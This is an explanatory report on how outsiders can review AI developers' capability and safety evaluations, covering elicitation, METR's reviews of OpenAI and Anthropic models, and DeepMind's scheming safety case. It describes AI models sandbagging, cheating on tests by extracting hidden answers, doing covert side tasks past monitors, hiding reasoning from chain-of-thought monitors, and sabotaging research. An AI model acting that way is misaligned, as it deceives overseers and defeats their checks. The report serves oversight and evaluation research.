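The weapons questions had a different problem. Anthropic set the threshold at matching or beating experts with doctorates on 27 of the 33 questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat them on 17. A model could therefore beat the experts on three-quarters of the questions and still be below the threshold, even though the test was supposed to show what a novice could achieve with the model's help. Anthropic might have had a good reason for setting the threshold so high, but its description of the test doesn't include one.

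### Signs of weak elicitation

Reviewers should look for any sign that the testers restricted the model, as Northgate did with Heron, that the model gave up early, or that it lacked a tool real users could supply.

Stein-Perlman's most striking example was a cyber test from Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on it, then 100% when other researchers improved the elicitation. Each task contained a program with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets too much input overwrite neighbouring memory, and the model had to find an input that exploited it. Meta's testers showed the model the code and required it to reply with only the answer and no reasoning. They concluded from the low scores across all models that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence.

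Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, ran the test again. They let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python programs. They also repeated Meta's original method with more attempts, so the effects of tools and attempts can be separated. These are GPT-4 Turbo's average scores, where 1.00 is perfect:

| Method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
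|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reasoning and tools produced most of the improvement, and extra attempts closed the remaining gap. Small changes to the instructions also affected scores. Meta didn't tell the model in its prompt that it needed to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with twenty attempts.

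A higher score can also be misleading. On a second set of Meta's tests, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 with tools and twenty attempts, but some of the programs had an unintended flaw that made them easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55. They also thought the tools needed to improve substantially before making a real difference to security researchers' daily work. These tests always contain a flaw to find, whereas much of the work in a real system is deciding where to look. Stein-Perlman agreed that the model wasn't dangerous but objected that Meta's results could not have shown this.

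A careful reader could have spotted the problem in advance, because Meta had published its prompts and code. Developers usually reveal much less. Stein-Perlman said that public information did not allow a systematic analysis of elicitation and that he had cherry-picked his examples. These examples show that developers sometimes underestimate their models badly, but not how often.

### Why the number of attempts matters

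OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at each AI research task. Stein-Perlman objected that real users can often try several times or pick the best of several outputs.

If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails ten in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It therefore has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, a model that succeeds on each attempt with probability p succeeds at least once in n independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

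Google DeepMind's scores show how much this can matter. According to Stein-Perlman, the company first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. If each attempt had a 0.15 chance of success, eight independent attempts would be enough to produce that rise, since 1 − 0.85⁸ is about 0.73.

An average over many tasks is harder to interpret. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 42 programming problems that would each take a software engineer more than an hour. The model solved 9.65 of them on average, or 23%, and the threshold was 50%. If it had a 23% chance on every problem, it would solve more than half of them within three attempts and about 93% within ten. But if it always solved the same ten problems and no others, extra attempts would make no difference. A reviewer needs the success rate on each problem to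 know which case is closer to the truth.

The right number of attempts also depends on whether the user can recognize a success. A hacker can see that a program has crashed, so ten attempts are nearly as good as one attempt by a much more reliable model. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which one works, so scoring the best of ten answers would overstate how much the model helps that person.

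Developers can allow for repeated attempts by setting a lower threshold. In another test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on removing near-duplicate entries from a file, Anthropic set the threshold at success in 20% of trials. The model succeeded in 4 out of 30, or 13%. This kind of threshold is sensible, but 30 trials are too few to show that the model's true success rate was below it, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 30%.

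### Other people's scores and earlier statements

If someone else has run the same test on the same model, a reviewer can compare the scores. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and 1 matches a human expert's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24, and its predecessor, often called Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21. But METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on these tasks, according to Stein-Perlman. METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

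Anthropic had warned in the system card that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, which it aimed to reduce in future. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He allowed that there might be a good reason for the gap, but thought Anthropic should have explained it either way. The discrepancy shows that 0.24 is a poor estimate of the most Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do, but not that the model was dangerous, since even 0.51 is only about halfway to the expert's score.

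Before drawing such a conclusion, the reviewer should check that both testers used the same model version and conditions. Chan gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement, which compared the model's score of 88.7% on a general-knowledge test with competing models' scores. OpenAI had let only GPT-4o reason step by step. Under the same conditions as the others, it scored 87.2%. Chan advises trusting the specific numbers in such announcements, which are almost always correct, more than the headline claims.

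Comparing a report with the developer's earlier statements can reveal a change of standard. In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, a valid rule-out test because the model's scores were too high. Stein-Perlman found that for Claude 4, the company reported that its models were below the LAB-Bench threshold and didn't mention its earlier judgement. Anthropic had also planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because developers could probably make a model with a 10% success rate much more reliable. It later used single attempts for AI research tasks, although its cyber tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed between 5 and 30. Developers may have good reasons for such changes, but they should explain them.

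A reviewer can also compare the report with the developer's safety policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria to find out what each company had committed to. A reviewer can do the same on a smaller scale by listing the tests, thresholds and responses that the developer promises in its policy and looking for each in the report.

### Replies to the critique

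The discussions under the essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* on LessWrong and the EA Forum include no official reply from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The best defence of the companies came from a commenter who thought Anthropic's high thresholds were reasonably defensible. The commenter argued that current tests didn't require a model to remember things over a long period or learn on the job, so a model could do very well on them and still be of little practical use. But the commenter also criticized Anthropic for not explaining its reasoning, and couldn't see why this argument would make Opus 4 possibly dangerous but not Sonnet 4.

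If this defence is correct, a high score on the tests doesn't show that a model is dangerous. The developer then needs other evidence that a model with such a score is safe, because the test can no longer rule out danger. The defence makes the thresholds more reasonable, but it doesn't fix the reports, which didn't include the argument.

Other commenters disagreed about how much the tests missed. One claimed that Sonnet 4 could already find previously unknown software flaws and that anyone who got worse results lacked skill. This commenter was still reporting the flaws to the software's makers and gave no details readers could check. Another asked who decides what counts as a good test. On the EA Forum copy of the essay, a sceptic thought companies had little reason to publish anything unflattering, but noted that outsiders can test the public models, which limits how far a company can mislead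 them. Stein-Perlman was unsure how much this mattered, since he didn't expect test results to greatly influence companies' safeguards or release decisions.

### Applying the steps to later reports

The companies' central claim about biology changed within three months. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI came to say that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. The companies now relied on filters to block dangerous outputs and on security measures to keep extremists from stealing the models.

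The criticism that elicitation was weak applies only to the capabilities a developer still rules out, such as serious help to a state, because weak elicitation can't undermine an admission that a model may be dangerous. The reviewer's other questions also apply to the safeguards. The developer should say who tried to get past the filters, for how long, and how much they knew about how the filters worked. It should also say what success rate would have been too high. Claims about security are harder to check from outside because a detailed description would help attackers. Reviewers should take the same approach to OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement about Astra.

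Newer models have made the 2025 scores on AI research obsolete. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's published records, lists success rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are not comparable with 0.24 or 0.51 because the page counts each run as a success or a failure. But a developer could hardly use RE-Bench to argue that a model like Opus 4.6 is bad at research engineering. A reviewer of a 2026 report should check what has replaced such tests, and whether the developer still relies on any that its models nearly always pass.

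### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

A small team can go much further with public documents if the developer has set out its argument clearly. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It had two main premises:

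1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the situation it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both are true, the model can't cause severe harm even if it tries. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering. Reviewers break a case down into claims, the arguments connecting them and the supporting evidence. They then look for defeaters, or reasons the case might be wrong, until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total.

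Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they would not all follow the same line of thought. They then checked its scope and logic, built their own model of the system, worked out ways it could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate. They tried to show that the system was unsafe because a safety case's creators tend to look for support for it. Many of the reviewers' final concerns had already come up in the first reading, especially from those with more experience of AI testing and safety engineering. A team with much less time could therefore still learn a lot from several independent readings.

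Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. The company didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. They modelled a realistic deployment as eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

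Barrett and colleagues used historical cases to dispute Google DeepMind's claim, made in support of its first premise, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither incident required anyone to be stealthy.

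The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it shows only that controls can fail quickly. Both cases were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to get a harmful change past people who might be looking for one. Still, if a single bad update can get through by mistake, a deliberate one would probably not require the stealth of the most skilled humans. The safety case offered little evidence that it would. Barrett and colleagues found that its support amounted to a short comparison between AI systems and human employees. AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can review, and many copies may share one flaw.

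On the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these particular tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. One reason was sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which Google DeepMind hadn't ruled out. Suppose a capable model would choose to fail the tests half the time. Even if an incapable model always failed, a failure would be only twice as likely from it as from the capable model, which is weak evidence. The reviewers published no such numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective. They found the exercise useful as a discipline but made little direct use of its output.

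Some of their standards were very demanding. They noted that safety engineers often require a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm, and that no known method can demonstrate this by black-box testing alone. If each independent trial has a failure probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 3/p trials. With p at one in a billion, that is about three billion trials without a failure, which supports their claim. No AI developer could meet this standard by testing, so failing to meet it does not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. However, the limits of testing support the reviewers' broader point that a developer also needs evidence about its oversight, its control over model updates and its safety culture.

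Barrett and colleagues praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said that its gaps reflected the state of the field. The company clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers had to work from public documents. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had an unpublished list of hazards, model of the deployed system or estimate of the remaining risk. They also could not examine the human oversight that the first premise depended on.

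Without closer contact with the company, Barrett and colleagues spent part of their four person-months reconstructing material that the company may already have had, and completed only one round of what they think should be a repeated exchange. Closer contact would have let them send the case back as soon as they saw that its scope was unclear and ask for the missing documents before going further.

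## Checking the test method and repeating the tests

Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case after the company had published it. A developer can get outside help earlier by asking for comments on a test it is still designing or by letting another team test the model before release.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model and train it further, and the developer can't recall it or add filters later. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but testing only that version would not show what an attacker could turn it into. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the larger model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology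 and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They compared the retrained model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High capability.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few teams outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this work. OpenAI therefore asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods and results instead.

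According to METR (2025), OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The reviewers also had a question session with the researchers. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that the researchers had trained in a similar way, so the reviewers commented on the method before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss. They could therefore help improve those experiments, but they could not vouch for the results.

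OpenAI kept the scope narrow. A recommendation had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. The company didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise or whether its thresholds were valid. It also excluded attackers with more resources than it had assumed, and cases such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes its own version. The second exclusion matters for an open-weight model because an attacker with few resources could download the start-up's version.

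METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests but not on this one. Any claim that a similar model was below the High threshold would therefore probably depend heavily on ProtocolQA.

| METR's high-urgency recommendation | What OpenAI did, according to METR |
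|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and retested all the models |
| Train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added such material |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computing at test time | Published this for one test |
| State the attacker's assumed computing power, expertise and data | Defined them in the paper |
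| Separate refusals from inability | Reported scores for a version trained not to refuse |
| Publish clear criteria for High capability and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained what ProtocolQA adds but did not publish the criteria |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a new test among its responses to the reviewers. This was probably the most useful change, because it made OpenAI's conclusion less dependent on one imperfect test. ProtocolQA uses public material that a model may have seen in training or can find online. For the new test, biologists wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. Twelve other experts answered the same 52 questions for comparison.

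After the extra training, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on all the others. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. The training made little difference in cybersecurity, and Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures there to general weaknesses such as poor time management. They acknowledged that larger training sets or better tools might have produced a more dangerous model. They also warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach High capability even if each release seemed to add little.

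### What OpenAI declined to do

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as high-urgency. In the model card, OpenAI explains why it declined the other three high-urgency ones. One was to let the model generate several answers in every test and pick the best, but OpenAI expected little gain beyond what it had already tried. Another was to compare refusals in open and closed models. OpenAI thought this would reveal little because its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless questions used as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

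The third recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA in the thresholds, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a unique safety signal and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Keeping ProtocolQA was reasonable, since the alternative was to have no test of a crucial skill. But the reply also shows how little the reviewers could influence the way OpenAI drew conclusions from the scores.

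METR and OpenAI later disagreed about that step. OpenAI listed "clarified the preparedness criteria" among the changes it had made. METR considered the same recommendation only partially addressed, which may be why it credits OpenAI with implementing eight of its 17 recommendations when OpenAI claimed nine. OpenAI had first told METR that it decides on High capability through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR suggested that developers at least share their current thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

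METR published its account in October 2025, about two months after the release. OpenAI had the right to approve the text and required one material change. It asked METR to remove a comparison of the published paper with the earlier draft from the discussion of OpenAI's response on thresholds, because OpenAI considers pre-release drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers can't see how OpenAI's wording developed on the one high-urgency point that METR considered unresolved.

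### Outside tests before release

When outsiders test a model before release, they seldom rerun the developer's tests exactly. More often, they measure the same kind of ability with their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests exactly only when the results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside work on autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. It gave testers early versions of the model and some of its own results. Biology and cyber testers also received versions with fewer safeguards, and several groups could read the model's reasoning.

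OpenAI also asked biologists to try their own scenarios on GPT-5 and on an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. The biologists used a helpful-only version and rated how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Such ratings can reveal weaknesses that a fixed set of questions misses, but the novice ratings are experts' guesses rather than measurements.

Government institutes can test abilities that are too sensitive for most private groups to test. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements also support testing in classified settings. Classification protects dangerous test questions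 but makes it harder for the public to learn whether the institute's results agree with the developer's.

Private testers have other ways to keep their questions secret. OpenAI says it offers not to retain testers' data "where needed". SecureBio instead ran its gpt-oss tests together with OpenAI. The results are also confidential at first. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI define outputs from an unreleased model, and any work based on them, as the company's confidential information. Testers therefore need written permission to publish their findings before the release, when the findings could most influence it.

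Time also limits outside testing, as it did in the roughly week-long evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and so does the testers' own capacity. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model some time after release or not at all. As of November 2026, METR's list of evaluation reports ran up to Claude Opus 5.5 but included none on OpenAI's Astra.

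### Where the results differed

The retrained gpt-oss looked slightly riskier on SecureBio's tests than on OpenAI's own. It generally scored below o3 on OpenAI's biology tests, but Wallace and colleagues found that the two models performed about equally on average on SecureBio's four tests. This didn't overturn OpenAI's conclusion about the safety of gpt-oss, since OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. But it removed most of the apparent gap between the models, so the conclusion depended more heavily on whether OpenAI had classified o3 correctly. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained model also scored only about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that attackers could already download, even when R1 could search the web. This small gap supports OpenAI's claim that the release would add only a little to existing risks.

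Some differences in scores come from the resources testers give the model. UK AISI tested models on simulated computer networks and raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Two careful teams with different budgets could therefore get quite different scores from the same model on the same test.

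Other differences come from how testers treat successes achieved by cheating. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Staff then read the runs and found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. For the next model METR reported on in detail, the problem was too large to correct for.

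### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. It used its standard measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. One of the measure's creators explains in a note published by METR (2026) that a horizon of 11 hours means the model can replace 11 hours of human labour at that success rate, not that it can work alone for 11 hours. People often overstate the measure's precision, according to the same note.

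To calculate it, METR tests the model on tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. For a model that completes nearly all the short tasks, h depends heavily on the longest ones, and these are scarce. METR's suite has 228 tasks, of which METR (2026) counts 31 that take a person eight hours or more.

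GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column below applies the formula to a 16-hour task, with b set to 1, to show how much the choice matters.

| How METR scores a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied success on a 16-hour task |
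|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 41% |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 82% |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given | More than 94% |

For GPT-5.6, the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, compared with about twice for GPT-5.4. The scoring rule also affects how GPT-5.6 ranks against its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

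None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done the work, so scoring the run as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving the run out avoids that mistake but loses information, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting the run as a success would misrepresent the model's software engineering ability, although finding a way to read a hidden answer is relevant evidence about its hacking ability.

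A better solution would be to close the loophole and run the task again, as Glazunov and Brand did when they removed an accidental flaw from Meta's tests. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer rules might help. Both remedies take time. If the developer and the tester don't agree on a scoring rule beforehand, each can later choose the figure that suits its argument.

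METR chose none of these figures, saying that none was a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That judgement may well be correct, but METR's own test did little to establish it, so the independent assessment on this question depended partly on the developer's results.

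METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI had detected incidents during internal use and told METR about them. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer such problems, since the model might have learned to hide them. Testing a finished model can't show whether it is honest or hides its misbehaviour well, so METR says that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

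### OpenAI's advice to outside testers

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) came out four weeks before METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. It mainly advises testers to decide what claim they want to support before choosing a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. To find the most a model can do, testers should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably assemble. To compare models, they should test them all under the same conditions. A standard harness can hide abilities. GPT-5.5, for instance, did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness preserved the relevant parts of a long session.

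If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants testers to present the score as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average, which a serious attacker might be willing to pay. The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on the setting. In their gpt-oss experiments, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of professional capture-the-flag challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

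Testers should also check for anything that could distort a score, including cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research checked GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by suggesting to the model that high scores might block its release. It still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, which weakens the result.

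This is good advice, and much of it goes against OpenAI's short-term interest, since stronger elicitation makes it harder to claim that a model is below a threshold. It would have supported most of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss, such as distinguishing refusals from inability. OpenAI asks testers to include its own product, Codex, as a minimum setup for its models, but this is defensible because many users rely on Codex.

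The playbook is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cites METR's time horizon as a good example of a fixed setup for comparing models, but METR also had to judge whether the model had reached a threshold, which calls for the strongest setup. Testers are supposed to report which successes they disqualified and how much the result depends on that decision. METR gave all three figures, which showed that the result depended almost entirely on the scoring rule. The playbook doesn't specify which rule to use or call for testers to agree on one in advance.

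Its list of what a report should contain also leaves out how long the testers had, which matters because the strongest setup usually takes the longest to build. It doesn't ask the developer to disclose the score that would count as High or Critical, which METR had requested in the gpt-oss review. Without that score, testers could follow all of the advice and still be unable to tell whether their result is above or below the developer's threshold.

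## Reviewing a report with confidential access

OpenAI asked METR to comment on how it had tested gpt-oss, but not on its thresholds or its decision to release the weights. Anthropic gave METR a broader task in August 2025, when it shared the unredacted draft of a risk report and asked METR to comment publicly on the whole argument. METR reviewed another Anthropic risk report in February and March 2026. For both Anthropic reviews, METR published a detailed account of its procedure, which other reviewers can copy or improve on.

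### What Anthropic argued

Both reports concern sabotage, which Anthropic (2025) defines as autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, falsify the results of safety research or corrupt the training data of its successor. Neither report covers deliberate misuse by people. The 2025 report covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the 2026 report covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded in both that the risk was very low but not negligible. In 2025 it gave no probability because it thought the routes to harm were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on one.

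The argument rests partly on the models' alignment and partly on their limited abilities. Anthropic's alignment tests found no sign that the models had consistent dangerous goals. Its capability tests suggested that a model with such goals could not carry out a complicated plan unnoticed. The alignment evidence also depends on the capability evidence, because a model that could hide its intentions well could behave perfectly during an alignment test.

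Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of work on its own. It also claimed that on complex tasks the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when instructed to.

Three tests supported the claim about hiding. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to finish an innocent main task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it always gave the side task away. In the second test, Opus 4 had to do machine-learning research badly on purpose. It either sabotaged the work obviously enough for a weaker model to notice or did the work adequately. In the third, it had to misbehave rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. It did extremely poorly under the conditions most like real use. Anthropic warned that it was not highly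 confident in its elicitation on any of the three tests.

Anthropic then considered nine pathways to catastrophe. For each, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. If sabotage required a complicated plan, even modest monitoring would probably stop an unskilled model. The model's lack of skill was much less reassuring for simple actions, such as leaking the company's documents.

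Little depended on the result in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for a document that Anthropic's policy would require only for more capable models.

### How the 2025 review worked

Anthropic sent the draft to a small team at METR on 20 August 2025, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The two sides discussed it in a shared Slack channel. METR also received a draft critique by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from the alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. This gave METR a source of evidence outside the company.

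METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist. After reading the draft and the answers, it requested more detail on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its automated monitors
- a "deceptive AI" character that early versions of Opus 4 sometimes adopted, probably because they had trained on published transcripts of Anthropic's own research
- how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models
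- whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had reported a problem with the risk report or the documents it relied on

Anthropic provided evidence about the monitors and the deceptive character. METR did not measure the monitors' accuracy itself. It considered testing them on its own collection of transcripts of misbehaving models, but decided against this after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the misbehaviour didn't closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. On the last subject, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its scaling policy related to sabotage.

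METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with what staff believed. Anthropic asked on Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR meant to interview people who had not seen the company's answers, so that they could not simply repeat them. But it interviewed only one person before it finished the review, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

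One interview is a weak check. If one in five relevant employees knew that a particular answer was wrong, a reviewer who interviewed one relevant employee at random would miss the error 80% of the time, compared with about 11% for ten such interviews (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Volunteers are not a random sample, so the reviewer should choose some of the interviewees.

METR sent its criticisms to Anthropic, which revised the report, and METR then revised its review. The published review, dated 28 October, covers the version that METR received two days earlier. By then Anthropic had released the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the report did not straightforwardly apply to them.

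### The assurance checklist

METR listed ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR published the assumptions but could not publish the answers. It also asked Anthropic to make the answers available to employees, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

Two of the assumptions are about hidden abilities. The first is that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability relevant to its thresholds for autonomy or AI research. After such training, a low score might reflect a superficial change that someone else could undo. The second is that no version of the model, at any point in training, had pretended to be less capable, reasoned about how to do badly in tests, or otherwise tried to mislead the testers. Anthropic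 also had to confirm that it had run monitoring that should have detected such behaviour.

Three assumptions concern the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so they are less useful if the model does its important thinking elsewhere. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do an unusual amount of computation between one visible piece of text and the next, enough to think about something like deliberate underperformance without writing it down. METR also needed access to the raw reasoning rather than a summary.

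The remaining assumption about reasoning is that Anthropic knew of nothing that would make it look misleadingly clear, honest or harmless. METR divided this into four parts:

- The model had learned to reason from general training on text and from reinforcement learning that rewarded outcomes, and nobody had summarized or altered the reasoning.
- Anthropic had not directly trained the reasoning to be readable or to win people's approval.
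- Anthropic had not penalized the model for writing about scheming, deception, cheating or similar behaviour.
- The reasoning had not turned out to be less legible or less faithful than that of other models.

The part about penalties matters because a model penalized for writing "I will cheat" may learn to cheat without writing it.

Three more assumptions concern whether METR had seen the model at its best. Anthropic had to confirm that the model had no important innovations unknown to METR, such as the ability to learn during use or a notepad shared by many copies, and that none of its abilities depended on tools, settings or elicitation methods Anthropic had withheld. METR's access and information also had to be good enough to produce results comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. These assumptions guard against the kind of weak elicitation that lowered Heron's score.

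The last two are catch-alls. One is that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's test results would be misleading, apart from the problems that affect all such tests. The other is that it had not withheld any information that researchers would consider essential for estimating the most the model could do on its own.

The checklist's main weakness is that many of its items cover only what the company knows. A developer that never investigated whether its test results were misleading could truthfully answer that it knew of no reason to think so. Only the item on deliberate underperformance also covers whether the company investigated. A reviewer who reuses the checklist should extend this to the other items by asking who checked, when and how.

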